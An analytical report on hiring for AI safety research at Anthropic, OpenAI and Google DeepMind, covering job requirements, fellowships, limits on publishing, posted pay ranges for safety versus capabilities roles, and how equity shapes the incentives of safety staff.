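Anthropic is stricter about education for the capabilities job. It asks pre-training applicants for a master's degree or PhD in computer science, machine learning or a related field, but tells alignment applicants that they need no formal credentials. Both postings also contain the template line about a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience, so an excellent engineer without a master's might still get the pre-training job. Anthropic is stricter about research experience for the alignment job. It wants alignment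 applicants to have already contributed to empirical AI research, while its ideal pre-training engineer is "eager to learn more about machine learning research".

Anthropic wants alignment applicants to "care about the impacts of AI", which most people do. It hopes pre-training applicants will care about the societal impacts of their work and also have "ambitious goals for AI safety". Surprisingly, if read literally, this means Anthropic expects more concern for safety from the people who make its models more capable than from alignment researchers. Anthropic may think alignment applicants don't need to be told, or it may want safety-minded people in pre-training because many decisions there affect how a model turns out. The wording could also be ordinary mission language, which tends to attract applicants to any job.

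OpenAI's matched pair is quite different. For the Misalignment Research job, OpenAI wants at least four years' experience in AI red-teaming, security research or a related safety field, and a strong research record. It treats a postgraduate degree as "nice to have". It also wants someone who already thinks about these problems "night and day" and agrees with the OpenAI Charter, the company's statement of principles. For the RL/Reasoning job, OpenAI asks for a background in reinforcement learning research, fast iteration and good coding. It doesn't require a minimum number of years' experience, a degree or an interest in safety.

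The Misalignment Research job doesn't show that OpenAI sets a higher bar for safety staff, because the job is for a senior researcher and some of the difference is probably due to rank. OpenAI's Alignment Science posting is also a counterexample, since OpenAI mentions no degree or minimum years of experience there. It suggests competitive programming or mathematics contests as evidence of technical ability, and someone who met these criteria would also suit a capabilities team.

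| Posting | Degree | Experience | Safety knowledge | Stated motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Science (Anthropic) | No credentials needed | Significant engineering, some AI research | Some familiarity | Cares about AI's impacts |
| Pre-training (Anthropic) | Master's or PhD | Record of building complex systems | Not required | Cares about society, has goals for AI safety |
| Misalignment Research (OpenAI) | Optional | Four or more years in a safety-related field | Extensive | Preoccupied with the problem |
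| Alignment Science (OpenAI) | Not mentioned | Hands-on work with large models | Helpful | Wants trustworthy AI |
| RL/Reasoning (OpenAI) | Not mentioned | Reinforcement learning research | Not mentioned | Loves cutting-edge research |

Most of these criteria are preferences. OpenAI lists them under "You might thrive in this role if", and Anthropic encourages people to apply even if they don't meet every qualification. The postings are therefore better evidence of whom the companies hope to attract than of whom they would reject.

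### How Google DeepMind screens applicants

Google DeepMind's AGI safety team has been more open about how it chooses people. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) put "mission alignment" at the top of their list of criteria, followed by agency and teamwork. They use the term to mean accepting that AGI might come soon, that it could threaten humanity's existence, and that the team has a responsibility to do something about it. They say team members disagree a good deal about the details and the best plan.

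The team checks for this, which makes the criterion more informative than a line about passion for safety. It asks applicants to write one paragraph on why they would be a good fit and one on why they want to join, in "simple blunt language", and a person reads them. Applicants whose careers haven't dealt with extreme AI risks have to explain the change of direction. A short screening interview follows, then about four longer interviews for a fairly small number of candidates, and finally interviews to match people to teams. The process usually takes at least a couple of months.

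Screening for beliefs rules out good engineers who think the danger is exaggerated. Farquhar and Shah think it is still worthwhile, since people who share a goal can coordinate in ways that other teams struggle to. They may well be right about coordination. But a team selected for its belief in severe risk is also less likely to notice if it has overestimated that risk, and outsiders who doubt the risk will find the team's conclusions easier to dismiss.

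The engineering requirement is changing too. Some roles don't require research experience, but every researcher has to be a fairly skilled engineer. Candidates may use AI coding agents in all the engineering interviews, and Farquhar and Shah expect most people who don't use them to fail. The requirement is about how much a person can get done with these tools, so years of writing code by hand probably count for less than they used to. Wiblin, summarising his interview with Shah, notes that conceptual ability and research taste still matter despite the growing demand for software engineering.

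### Experience and fellowships

AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) found that only 11 of the 69 roles open at safety organisations outside the frontier labs on 17 June 2026 stated a minimum level of experience. The median minimum was four years. It classed 6% of the roles, or about four, as accessible to people early in their careers, while 46% had an explicitly senior title. Anthropic, which the site analysed separately, had a similar share of early-career roles.

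Four years is a long minimum for experience in a field this young. When 80,000 Hours interviewed Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind, he was 26 and had worked on interpretability for about four years. Strictly applied, a four-year minimum would have excluded him until roughly then, although he already had many well-cited papers.

The median is unreliable, though, because it comes from only eleven postings, and AIS Hiring Snapshot warns that company templates influence it. The wider sample is also lopsided. According to AIS Hiring Snapshot's *Coverage roster* (2026), 24 of the 69 roles were at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and 15 were at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. Several well-known groups, including Redwood Research and GovAI, weren't counted because their job pages have no feed that a program can read.

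The 6% figure depends heavily on how an accessible role is defined. A role counted only if its title included a word such as "intern", "fellow" or "junior", or if its description set a minimum of two years' experience or less. Anthropic's Alignment Science posting meets neither condition, yet Anthropic says that applicants need no credentials. So the count probably misses some jobs that a talented newcomer could get. AIS Hiring Snapshot argues that the true picture is worse than its figures suggest, because organisations fill many senior jobs without advertising them. Including those jobs would lower the share of jobs open to newcomers, but not the number.

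Many newcomers enter the field through fellowships, which pay them to spend a few months on research under an experienced mentor. Some labs run their own, and lab researchers also mentor people through independent programmes such as MATS. Nanda alone has mentored about 50 people in four years. Around ten members of Google DeepMind's safety team supervised roughly 50 outside researchers in the year to early 2025, producing about 25 papers. Farquhar and Shah say that many of the team's alumni now work full-time in safety at organisations including Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute. AIS Hiring Snapshot counts job openings, so it could easily miss programmes that recruit through their own application forms.

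For an employer, a fellowship is a long and fairly cheap work trial. After watching someone deal with failed experiments for three months, a mentor knows much more about them than an interviewer could learn in an hour. The fellow also gains a paper and a reference, which can make up for not having a PhD.

But fellowships select for more than ability. They suit people who can live on a temporary stipend, move to another city and risk having no job at the end. A 24-year-old graduate can usually do this more easily than a 40-year-old engineer with children, even though the engineer may have more of the skills that safety teams now want. Mentors also tend to choose people who find their research questions interesting, and applicants have to know that the programmes exist, so those selected probably already agree on which risks matter. Fellowships usually aim to produce papers, while Google DeepMind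 increasingly needs people who can put known methods into production. Fellowships may therefore be better at supplying alignment researchers than the engineers who would implement their ideas.

### Papers as a requirement and papers as a promise

Whether applicants need publications is separate from whether employees may publish. Anthropic favours alignment applicants who have experience writing papers but doesn't require it, and its sample projects for the job include helping to write papers, blog posts and talks. For the Misalignment Research job, OpenAI accepts publications, open-source projects or important internal work as evidence of a research record. It doesn't mention past publications in the Alignment Science posting, although that posting has the clearest promise of future ones.

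That promise has conditions. OpenAI wants the hire to produce "externally publishable research" when the results "advance the broader science of alignment". A result can be publishable without OpenAI publishing it, and the posting doesn't make clear who decides. The Misalignment Research hire would write "internal or external papers", so a researcher whose work never left the company could still meet the description, though OpenAI also says in that posting that the team actively shares its findings on misalignment. In both postings, OpenAI expects some safety work to become public, but neither gives a researcher the right to publish a particular result.

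A lab that hires people for their publications and then stops them from publishing benefits from the openness of universities and other labs while adding nothing to it. Its researchers also lose bargaining power, because after three years they would have little new work that another employer could read. OpenAI accepts "high-impact internal work" as evidence, which helps these people, but a new employer would have to rely on references to judge that work.

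### What the labs let staff publish

Google DeepMind's publication rules have had the most scrutiny. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) recounts an April 2025 Financial Times report, citing seven current and former scientists, that the company had introduced stricter vetting and more bureaucracy to protect its lead in AI. An extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) describes a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One current researcher couldn't imagine the company now releasing its 2017 paper on transformers, the design behind most of today's language models.

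An embargo on strategic papers mainly affects capabilities work, but another of the complaints is more serious for safety. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to researchers, the company held back work showing Google's models performing worse than others, as well as work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's. Finding weaknesses in models is a large part of safety research. DeepMind's side cited a responsible disclosure policy, according to a summary on the personal website joshuaberkowitz.us. Under such policies, researchers report a flaw privately and give the developer time to fix it before they publish, which would justify delaying a paper but not withholding it permanently.

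Carlini (2025), a security researcher who had resigned from the company a month earlier, had a similar complaint. In *Career Update*, he explained that he was leaving Google DeepMind after seven years because getting papers approved had become considerably harder. He studies attacks on machine learning systems and thinks research on their flaws should be open by default. To outsiders he seemed to be publishing without trouble, but he said he had managed it only by forcing his papers through, regardless of the rules. A steady flow of safety papers can therefore hide how hard it was to get them approved, and the published record doesn't show which researchers gave up.

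The Information reported that Meta had added an extra review before its Fundamental AI Research lab (FAIR), a group known for open research, could publish. Six people told the site that some members saw this as a new restriction. Yann LeCun, who co-founded the lab, told colleagues in September 2025 that perhaps he should resign as its chief scientist. According to heise's *FAIR*, a Meta spokesperson replied that "we have not prevented researchers from publishing". Both accounts can be true, since a review can slow papers down or discourage people from writing them without blocking any. FAIR isn't a safety team, so the episode is weak evidence about how Meta treats safety papers.

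OpenAI's best-documented dispute over publishing in 2025 concerned economics. Gizmodo, summarising a WIRED investigation, reported that the company had become "more guarded" about publishing negative findings, such as figures on the jobs AI might replace. At least two employees reportedly left over this. One was Tom Cunningham, who wrote in a farewell message that the economic research team was becoming a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. Fortune (2024) had already described Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, as one of several people at the company who faced problems over research they wanted to publish.

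In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, which raised the related question of what staff may tell outsiders before anything is published. OpenAI said they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The three dispute this. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI maintains that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared. The three also said they feared that OpenAI's messages about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement on safety. Staff may become more cautious whichever account is correct.

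### Whether safety papers get special treatment

Anthropic's hiring criteria probably reflect what its researchers are free to publish. Carlini, who moved there from Google DeepMind, understood that the company doesn't publish work on training better models and designing products, but does publish safety research, because safety shouldn't be a competitive advantage. He had talked to people there for more than twenty hours, from co-founders to junior researchers, and their answers were consistent. But he wrote this before starting the job, and he admitted that he had received special treatment and didn't know whether others would get the same assurances. The two Anthropic postings fit his description, since only the alignment one mentions papers.

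OpenAI's postings suggest a similar division between safety and capabilities work. Google DeepMind's safety team has continued to publish, and Farquhar and Shah use its tests for dangerous abilities and its technical roadmaps to attract applicants. They also encourage team members who value external research to advise projects outside the company, which lets them work openly on questions that don't need Google's models or computing power.

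Whether a company allows a safety paper to be published is likely to depend on why it might want to stop it. Most safety papers are fairly harmless if the company is worried about competitors copying its ideas, and it may even want others to adopt its methods. But if it is worried about embarrassment, safety papers are among the riskiest, because many of them show the company's own product lying, cheating or helping an attacker. A lab could therefore exempt safety research from its competitive embargo and still suppress the findings that the public most needs. A paper on a new training method that makes models more honest should be easier to publish than one showing that a recent release deceives its users.

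There are also good reasons to delay some safety papers. A detailed description of how to bypass a model's safeguards helps attackers until the company fixes the problem, and a test for biological weapons knowledge may itself contain dangerous information. An outsider who sees only that a paper hasn't appeared can't tell whether the company is holding it back for these reasons or to avoid embarrassment.

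### What scientists give up in order to publish

Economists have tried to measure how much the freedom to publish is worth to a scientist. Comparing salaries at firms that allow publishing with salaries at firms that don't can give the wrong answer, because firms that allow it may attract better scientists, who earn more anywhere.

Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) controlled for differences in ability by comparing several job offers made to the same person. Suppose a strong biologist is offered $130,000 by a secretive firm and $120,000 by one that lets its scientists publish, while a weaker biologist is offered $100,000 and $90,000 by similar firms. For each of them, the job with publishing pays $10,000 less. But if the strong biologist takes the job with publishing and the weaker one takes the job without, comparing their salaries would suggest that jobs with publishing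 pay $20,000 more.

In a simple version of the method, the salary in offer *j* to scientist *i* is

*w<sub>ij</sub>* = *a<sub>i</sub>* + *bP<sub>ij</sub>* + *e<sub>ij</sub>*

where *a<sub>i</sub>* is what employers in general will pay for that scientist, *P<sub>ij</sub>* is 1 if the job allows publishing and 0 if it doesn't, and *e<sub>ij</sub>* covers everything else. Subtracting one offer from another removes *a<sub>i</sub>*, because it is the same in both. What remains is an estimate of *b*, the effect of publishing on pay. In the example, *b* is -$10,000.

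Stern applied this approach to postdoctoral biologists and found that the more science-oriented offers paid less. This held when he excluded academic jobs, which pay less for many other reasons. The result depended critically on comparing offers made to the same person, as one would expect if better scientists go to more open firms. But the method can't account for every difference between jobs. If firms that allow publishing also have better equipment or shorter hours, some of the lower pay reflects those benefits instead.

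A single average also hides large differences between people. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, surveyed more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates who were about to look for jobs. Some would hardly give up publishing for any salary, but over a third of those most likely to seek industrial research jobs would give it up for no extra pay. Candidates required more pay to give it up if they wanted recognition from peers or wanted to contribute to society, and less if they cared more about money. Students at top institutions and those who thought themselves very able also required more to give it up, and they required higher pay even from firms that allowed publishing.

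In *The Price of Silence*, an earlier study of 1,400 junior life scientists, Sauermann and Roach measured this by asking for the lowest salary each person would accept at firms that differed only in their publishing rules. Differences in equipment and hours therefore couldn't affect the answers, but the choices were hypothetical, and people may accept less or demand more when they have a real offer. Sauermann and Roach concluded that a firm could keep its results secret cheaply by hiring scientists who don't care about publishing, at the risk of getting less able ones.

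### What this predicts for safety hiring

Nobody appears to have repeated these studies with AI safety researchers, so what follows is extrapolation from other fields. Stern's result implies that a lab has to pay more to hire the same person if it restricts publishing. Sauermann and Roach's result implies that the lab may not have to pay more if enough applicants don't mind the restriction, but that it will hire different people.

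Safety researchers would probably want more pay than most researchers to accept a job that bars them from publishing. Labs choose them partly for their concern about society, and Sauermann and Roach found that people who want to contribute to society put a higher price on publishing. This would give a lab a good recruiting reason to let safety staff publish while keeping capabilities research secret, even if it had no special belief in openness. The postings show roughly this division.

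Many safety researchers want to publish mainly to make AI safer. If the lab uses their results in its own models, they may not mind much when a paper is never published. *A taste for science* (Roach and Sauermann, 2010) found that PhD students who preferred industry to academia had a weaker "taste for science" and more interest in applied work. Carlini considered a university job and chose Anthropic mainly because he could influence frontier models before their release. For people like him, access to the models could make up for some restrictions on publishing.

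Tighter publishing rules should therefore be most likely to drive out researchers with strong reputations, good outside offers and findings they think the whole field needs. Those who stay will more often be people who want to improve the company's own products, and Google DeepMind's safety team now says it needs such people. It would be hard to tell from the team's postings whether it had changed its priorities or adapted to the people it could keep.

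The freedom to publish also complicates salary comparisons. If a lab pays an alignment researcher and a capabilities researcher the same but lets only the alignment researcher publish, the alignment researcher has the better deal, provided they care about publishing.

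## Pay for safety and capabilities roles compared

Frontier labs offer some safety researchers the same base salary as capabilities researchers and offer others much less. The size of the gap depends mostly on which postings an outsider compares. Posted pay ranges also leave out equity, which is probably worth more than the salary to many people at these companies.

### Why the postings include salaries

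Most employers don't advertise what a job pays. Like Deming and Kahn, the economists Batra, Michaud and Mongey found very little wage information in US online postings. Postings for professional jobs are especially likely to leave out pay. In Canada, Indeed Hiring Lab (2024) found that fewer than 30% of postings in fields such as finance, tech and engineering included a salary in early 2024, compared with more than 60% in security and cleaning.

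The labs publish pay mainly because of where they hire. California requires employers with 15 or more employees to include a pay scale in every job posting. According to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *California Equal Pay Act and Pay Transparency Law*, the rule covers any job that someone might do in the state, even remotely. It therefore applies to most of the labs' US research jobs. Colorado has a similar law but lets employers link to the range instead of printing it in the posting, as California requires, according to Morrison Foerster's *New Guidance on California’s Pay Transparency Law*. An employer that uses an outside job board must give the board the pay scale, and the board must publish it, so copies of the labs' postings on other websites usually include a salary too.

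Since 1 January 2026, California has defined a pay scale as a good-faith estimate of what an employer expects to pay "upon hire". Previously, it was the range the employer reasonably expected to pay for the position. The change was meant to stop employers from posting meaningless ranges just to comply, according to Morgan Lewis' *California Amends Pay Transparency Requirements* (2025). It also makes the top of a range more informative. If Anthropic posts a maximum of $500,000 for an alignment job in good faith, it doesn't expect to start anyone hired through that posting on a higher base salary.

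The new law allows fines of $100 to $10,000 per violation, according to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 642* (2025). An employer pays nothing for a first violation if it shows that it has added pay scales to all its open postings. A $10,000 fine matters little to a lab that pays engineers $500,000, but the lab still has a practical reason to post accurate ranges, because applicants will negotiate from them.

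The law also doesn't require employers to post bonuses, benefits or equity. It does count stock and bonuses as wages when an employee brings an equal pay claim, but those claims are about differences by sex, race or ethnicity. A lab could pay all its capabilities researchers more than all its safety researchers without breaking either rule, as long as this didn't also create a pay gap by sex, race or ethnicity.

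### The posted ranges

Pay parity means equal pay for safety and capabilities roles of the same level, place and employer. A posting usually gives the place and the employer but often not the level, so outsiders can only test for parity roughly. One simple test is to divide the midpoint of a safety job's range by the midpoint of a capabilities job's range. If the safety range runs from *L<sub>s</sub>* to *H<sub>s</sub>* and the capabilities range from *L<sub>c</sub>* to *H<sub>c</sub>*, the ratio is

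(*L<sub>s</sub>* + *H<sub>s</sub>*) / (*L<sub>c</sub>* + *H<sub>c</sub>*)

A ratio of 1 means that the midpoints are equal, and a ratio below 1 means that the safety job has the lower one.

The table below compares several safety jobs from earlier sections with some new postings. OpenAI's *RE/RS, Data Understanding* (2026) is for a researcher who would improve the data for pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pretraining* is also a pre-training role. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Production Model Post-Training* (2026) is for an engineer who would turn the resulting model into the version that customers use.

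The Google DeepMind safety jobs are *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) and *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training, DeepMind* (2026). The comparison job is *Senior Research Scientist, DeepMind* (2026), a general research job with no stated subject.

| Company | Job | Kind of work | Date | Posted pay range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Misalignment Research | Safety | Undated | $295,000–$445,000 | $370,000 |
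| OpenAI | Alignment Science | Safety | Undated | $250,000–$445,000 | $347,500 |
| OpenAI | RL/Reasoning | Capabilities | Undated | $295,000–$445,000 | $370,000 |
| OpenAI | Data Understanding | Capabilities | May 2026 | $445,000–$555,000 | $500,000 |
| Anthropic | Alignment Science | Safety | June 2026 | $350,000–$500,000 | $425,000 |
| Anthropic | Frontier Red Team | Safety | February 2026 | $350,000–$850,000 | $600,000 |
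| Anthropic | Production post-training | Mixed | March 2026 | $350,000–$500,000 | $425,000 |
| Anthropic | Pre-training | Capabilities | June 2026 | $350,000–$850,000 | $600,000 |
| Google DeepMind | AGI Safety and Alignment | Safety | July 2026 | $174,000–$253,000 | $213,500 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini Safety, senior staff | Safety | June 2026 | $262,000–$365,000 | $313,500 |
| Google DeepMind | Senior Research Scientist | General research | June 2026 | $174,000–$252,000 | $213,000 |

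Three of the OpenAI ranges come from the company's careers site, which doesn't date its postings. Anthropic's own application page listed the same alignment range in March 2026. The other figures come from job boards and investors' websites, which can introduce mistakes. One board lists Anthropic's alignment job at "$350,000 – $350,000" in the headline but gives the correct range further down.

### OpenAI: equal pay in one pair but not in others

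OpenAI's Misalignment Research and RL/Reasoning jobs have identical pay ranges, so the ratio is 1.0. Both are research jobs in San Francisco, which makes this the best match of the OpenAI pairs. However, OpenAI asks for more experience for the safety job. If the reasoning team hires less experienced people for the same money, capabilities work pays more for the same level of experience.

The Alignment Science job has the same maximum but starts at $250,000, which gives a ratio of 0.94. The lower starting point may only mean that OpenAI would consider more junior applicants.

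Safety pay compares much less well with pay for the Data Understanding job. That job's midpoint is $500,000, so the ratio is 0.74 for Misalignment Research and 0.70 for Alignment Science. Its lowest salary equals the highest salary for either safety job. Its highest, $555,000, is what OpenAI advertised for its Head of Preparedness, who would lead a safety team. Seniority may explain part of the gap, since OpenAI wants the data hire to have a strong record of new ideas and to run their own research agenda. But the Misalignment Research job is also for a senior researcher, so seniority probably doesn't explain all of it.

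OpenAI doesn't seem to have a lower pay scale for safety than for capabilities. If it did, the RL/Reasoning job should pay more than the Misalignment Research job, especially since the RL/Reasoning team has produced some of OpenAI's most important models. These four postings fit better with a premium for a few scarce skills, such as building pre-training datasets.

### Anthropic: equal floors and unequal ceilings

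Anthropic advertises a salary of $350,000 to $500,000 for its alignment job and $350,000 to $850,000 for its pre-training job. The midpoints are $425,000 and $600,000, a ratio of 0.71, and the difference comes entirely from the higher maximum for pre-training.

The production post-training role has the same pay range as the alignment role, a ratio of 1.0, and Anthropic (2026) still listed that range in July. But this is only partly a capabilities job, because Anthropic also uses post-training to make its models safer. The hire may have to respond to incidents at short notice, including at weekends. Anthropic mentions no such duty for alignment researchers, so they arguably have better conditions for the same pay.

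The 0.71 could be due to job levels. Suppose Anthropic has four levels of research engineer, with these base salaries:

- level 1: $350,000 to $425,000
- level 2: $425,000 to $500,000
- level 3: $500,000 to $650,000
- level 4: $650,000 to $850,000

Anthropic's posted ranges, and the 0.71 ratio, could arise whether or not it pays alignment researchers and pre-training engineers the same at each level. If pay is the same, the alignment posting may cover only levels 1 and 2 while the pre-training posting covers all four. Alternatively, both postings may cover the same levels, with Anthropic paying pre-training engineers more.

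The postings don't settle the matter. In *Research Engineer/Research Scientist, Pre-training*, Anthropic says the years of experience required will depend on the internal job level, which suggests that the posting covers several levels. But the June version of its alignment posting includes the same sentence, so it is probably part of the company template. The duties in the pre-training posting don't sound unusually senior either. The hire would lead "small research projects", which is a modest responsibility for someone paid $850,000.

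The midpoint is also a poor guide to average pay when a range is this wide, because a few highly paid people can raise the top of the range without changing what most of the team earns. Suppose Anthropic hires ten pre-training engineers, eight on $425,000 and two on $800,000. Their average salary is $500,000, not the $600,000 midpoint. If alignment researchers average $425,000, the true ratio of their pay to the engineers' is 0.85.

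The Frontier Red Team job is the best evidence that Anthropic doesn't cap safety salaries at $500,000, because its pay range is the same as for pre-training. The hire would work independently to set up a research programme on the risks that appear as powerful models spread through the economy, in areas such as national security, privacy and political power. Anthropic wants someone who has already created a research programme from scratch. This fits the idea that Anthropic keeps its widest pay range for jobs that could attract very senior people, whatever the subject.

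However, the other jobs with this range are for capabilities work. They include Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Knowledge Foundations* (2026), on a team that trains Claude to do professional tasks such as searching and analysing documents. Anthropic is probably willing to pay more for the best people in pre-training than for the best people it expects to recruit through its general alignment posting. It is less clear that an ordinary alignment researcher would earn more by changing teams.

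### How Anthropic's ranges changed

Anthropic's pay gap used to run the other way. The table shows the ranges for the same two jobs at four dates.

| Date | Alignment Science | Pre-training | Ratio of midpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | $280,000–$600,000 | – | – |
| March 2025 | $280,000–$690,000 | $315,000–$340,000 | 1.48 |
| January 2026 | $315,000–$340,000 | $340,000–$425,000 | 0.86 |
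| June 2026 | $350,000–$500,000 | $350,000–$850,000 | 0.71 |

The first alignment pay range comes from a 2024 Anthropic posting. The March 2025 ranges for alignment and pre-training come from Anthropic postings on a single job board, and the January 2026 ranges for the two roles come from Anthropic's own website.

Judging by Anthropic's job postings, its alignment researchers appeared to earn 48% more than its pre-training engineers in March 2025 and 29% less in June 2026. The real difference in pay probably didn't change that much. The maximum posted salary for alignment researchers fell from $690,000 to $340,000 in 2025, and a company competing for scarce researchers is unlikely to have halved its top offer. Anthropic more likely switched from one posting for several levels to a posting for a single level, then widened the range again.

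The minimum salaries changed more steadily. The alignment minimum was 11% below the pre-training minimum in March 2025, 7% below in January 2026 and equal by June. Anthropic appears to have been moving towards parity if only the minimums are compared, but away from it if only the midpoints are.

Equal minimums may not mean much, though. Anthropic's *Research Engineer (Senior Staff+), Safeguards Labs* (2026) also starts at $350,000, although "senior staff" is a title for very experienced engineers. In 2026 Anthropic seems to have used $350,000 as the standard minimum for US research jobs at any level. Including safety jobs in that standard would still be a form of parity, but it doesn't show that Anthropic judged alignment and pre-training work equally valuable.

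Anthropic has also offered the same pay ranges for safety and capabilities jobs. It offered $315,000 to $340,000 for pre-training in March 2025 and the same range for alignment by December. An interpretability engineering job paid $315,000 to $560,000 in January 2026, as did an undated version of *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling*, a job on the company's largest training runs. Anthropic probably has a small set of standard ranges and chooses one for each job. The Pretraining Scaling job later moved to the widest range, and a May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Research Engineer* had a maximum of $850,000.

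Competition for senior researchers is a more likely reason for the higher maximums than California's new definition, which the law firm Seyfarth expected might narrow posted ranges. After the definition took effect, the width of Anthropic's posted range instead grew from $25,000 to $150,000 for alignment and from $85,000 to $500,000 for pre-training.

### Google DeepMind: pay by seniority

Google DeepMind's pay ranges seem to depend on seniority. The ranges for the AGI safety engineer and the general research scientist are almost identical, while the senior staff job in Gemini safety has a midpoint of $313,500, nearly 50% more than the AGI safety job. Google DeepMind tells applicants that role, level and location determine its ranges.

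If anything, the AGI safety engineer gets slightly better terms than the research scientist. The safety job requires a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience and three years in software or machine learning, while the research job requires a PhD or equivalent experience and two years of leading a research agenda. But engineers and scientists may be on different career ladders, and a general research job is an imperfect proxy for a capabilities job. Comparing the senior staff safety job with a senior staff job on Gemini's main training team would be a better test, because any premium for scarce skills is likely to be largest in the most senior jobs.

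A safety researcher's base salary depends more on the employer than on whether the job is in safety or capabilities. The midpoint of the salary range for Anthropic's alignment job is twice that for Google DeepMind's AGI safety job. Within Anthropic, the pre-training midpoint is 41% higher than the alignment midpoint. Some of the gap between employers is due to job levels and Google's bonuses, but a difference this large suggests that a company's general pay policy affects safety salaries more than its view of safety does.

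### What the base salary leaves out

Of the three companies, only Google DeepMind gives bonus figures in these postings. Its target bonus is 15% of salary for the AGI safety engineer and 25% for the senior staff scientist. At the salary midpoints, these bonuses add about $32,000 and $78,000, which widens the gap between the two jobs from $100,000 to $146,000. OpenAI mentions performance-related bonuses for eligible employees but gives no amounts, and Anthropic stated in its January 2026 postings only that pay might include "incentive compensation".

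Equity is a much bigger omission. In 2024 Anthropic told alignment applicants that equity would be "a major component" of their pay, that it aimed to give more than the average company of its size, and that it would reveal the amount with the offer. OpenAI describes its equity as "generous". The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year, roughly four times the $370,000 salary midpoint for its Misalignment Research and RL/Reasoning jobs. A few huge grants probably raise that average above what a typical employee gets. Even so, a 10% difference in a $1.5 million grant is $150,000, as much as the gap between the lowest and highest salaries for either of those jobs, so two researchers with the same salary could easily have very different total pay.

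Individual offers also vary within the posted range. In 2024 Anthropic said that a new employee's salary would depend on their place on its internal performance ladders, based on experience, education, and performance in interviews or a work trial. At today's range, two newly hired alignment researchers could therefore have salaries $150,000 apart.

Visa records offer a partial check on salaries. US employers that sponsor workers for H-1B visas, the main visa for skilled staff, have to state the wage they are offering, and the Department of Labor publishes the data. These filings can show whether a lab actually pays base salaries near the top of its posted ranges, but they don't include equity. They also usually don't show which team a job is on, because many technical employees at the labs have the title "Member of Technical Staff" whether they work on alignment or pre-training.

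Competition for researchers in 2025 is a reason to doubt that equal base salaries mean equal total pay. Meta was recruiting people to build more capable models for a new superintelligence team, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A rival lab would have to respond with equity or special payments, which would go mostly to the people Meta was trying to hire and would not appear in a posted pay range.

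For less famous researchers, competition should push safety and capabilities pay closer together. Many alignment researchers have the skills for capabilities work, so a lab that paid them much less would risk losing them to its own pre-training team. This doesn't apply to people who refuse to do capabilities work, because they have fewer alternatives. Burbano's experiments also suggest that some workers accept lower pay from an employer with a good cause. A lab could probably fill many alignment jobs for less than it pays in pre-training, so the equal pay ranges at OpenAI and Google DeepMind are modest evidence that those companies don't take full advantage of their safety staff's motivation.

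The most sought-after capabilities researchers probably earn more in total than any comparable safety researcher. For everyone else, base salaries are often equal, but equity is unknown and could make total pay higher in either type of role.

### Policy, safeguards and jobs outside the labs

Safety jobs other than alignment research are harder to compare. The Safeguards Labs job starts at the same $350,000 as alignment and pre-training, so Anthropic doesn't appear to pay less for safeguards research. The Frontier Red Team job pays up to $850,000. It is in the Policy organisation, but the hire would do technical research. An analyst in the same organisation who writes briefings on legislation would probably earn much less, because Anthropic would be competing with law firms and think tanks for that person rather than with other AI companies.

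Governance jobs in the wider economy pay less. In the IAPP's 2025 survey, the median salary for people who worked only on AI governance was less than half of Anthropic's minimum for research jobs. The median for technical governance staff at technology companies was about the midpoint of Google DeepMind's posted range for an AGI safety engineer. The survey's medians are of actual salaries across many countries, so they aren't directly comparable with posted US ranges, but the difference is too large for method alone to explain. A count of safety jobs that gives a compliance officer and an alignment researcher equal weight won't show how differently employers pay them.

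Government can't match the labs' pay either. The UK AI Security Institute's 2025 postings offered most technical staff between £65,000 and £145,000, including an allowance for technical skills. In January 2026, an alignment research job at Anthropic was listed at £250,000 to £270,000 before equity. Someone at the top of the Institute's range would gain at least £105,000 a year by taking that job. Non-profit salaries vary widely, and some may be close to a lab's, but non-profits have no shares to give their staff.

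High pay for safety staff at the labs suggests that the labs value the work, but it also makes it harder for governments and non-profits to hire people who could check the labs' claims. Comparisons of pay within the labs don't capture this effect. Independent evaluators have to rely on people who will give up a large sum for their independence, or who expect to move to a lab later and may not want to annoy a future employer.

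### Equity and the interests of safety staff

Equity gives safety staff a financial interest in the growth of the company whose products they assess. Suppose a researcher holds $2 million in a lab's shares and finds a problem that would take three months to fix. If the delay would cut the company's value by 5%, it would cost the researcher $100,000. Even if nobody pressures them, they may find the case for releasing the model a little more convincing than they otherwise would.

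Shareholders have a financial reason to want safety work, because safety failures can also destroy value. A lab whose model helps with a major cyberattack could lose customers, face lawsuits and see its shares collapse. This reason is strong for failures that hurt the company soon and visibly, such as a product that leaks customers' data, but much weaker for catastrophic risks. A shareholder can't lose more than the value of the shares, while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. If a faster launch has a 99% chance of raising the share price by 20% and a 1% chance of wiping out the company and killing thousands of people, a shareholder who thinks only about the money would favor it, because the expected gain is nearly 19%.

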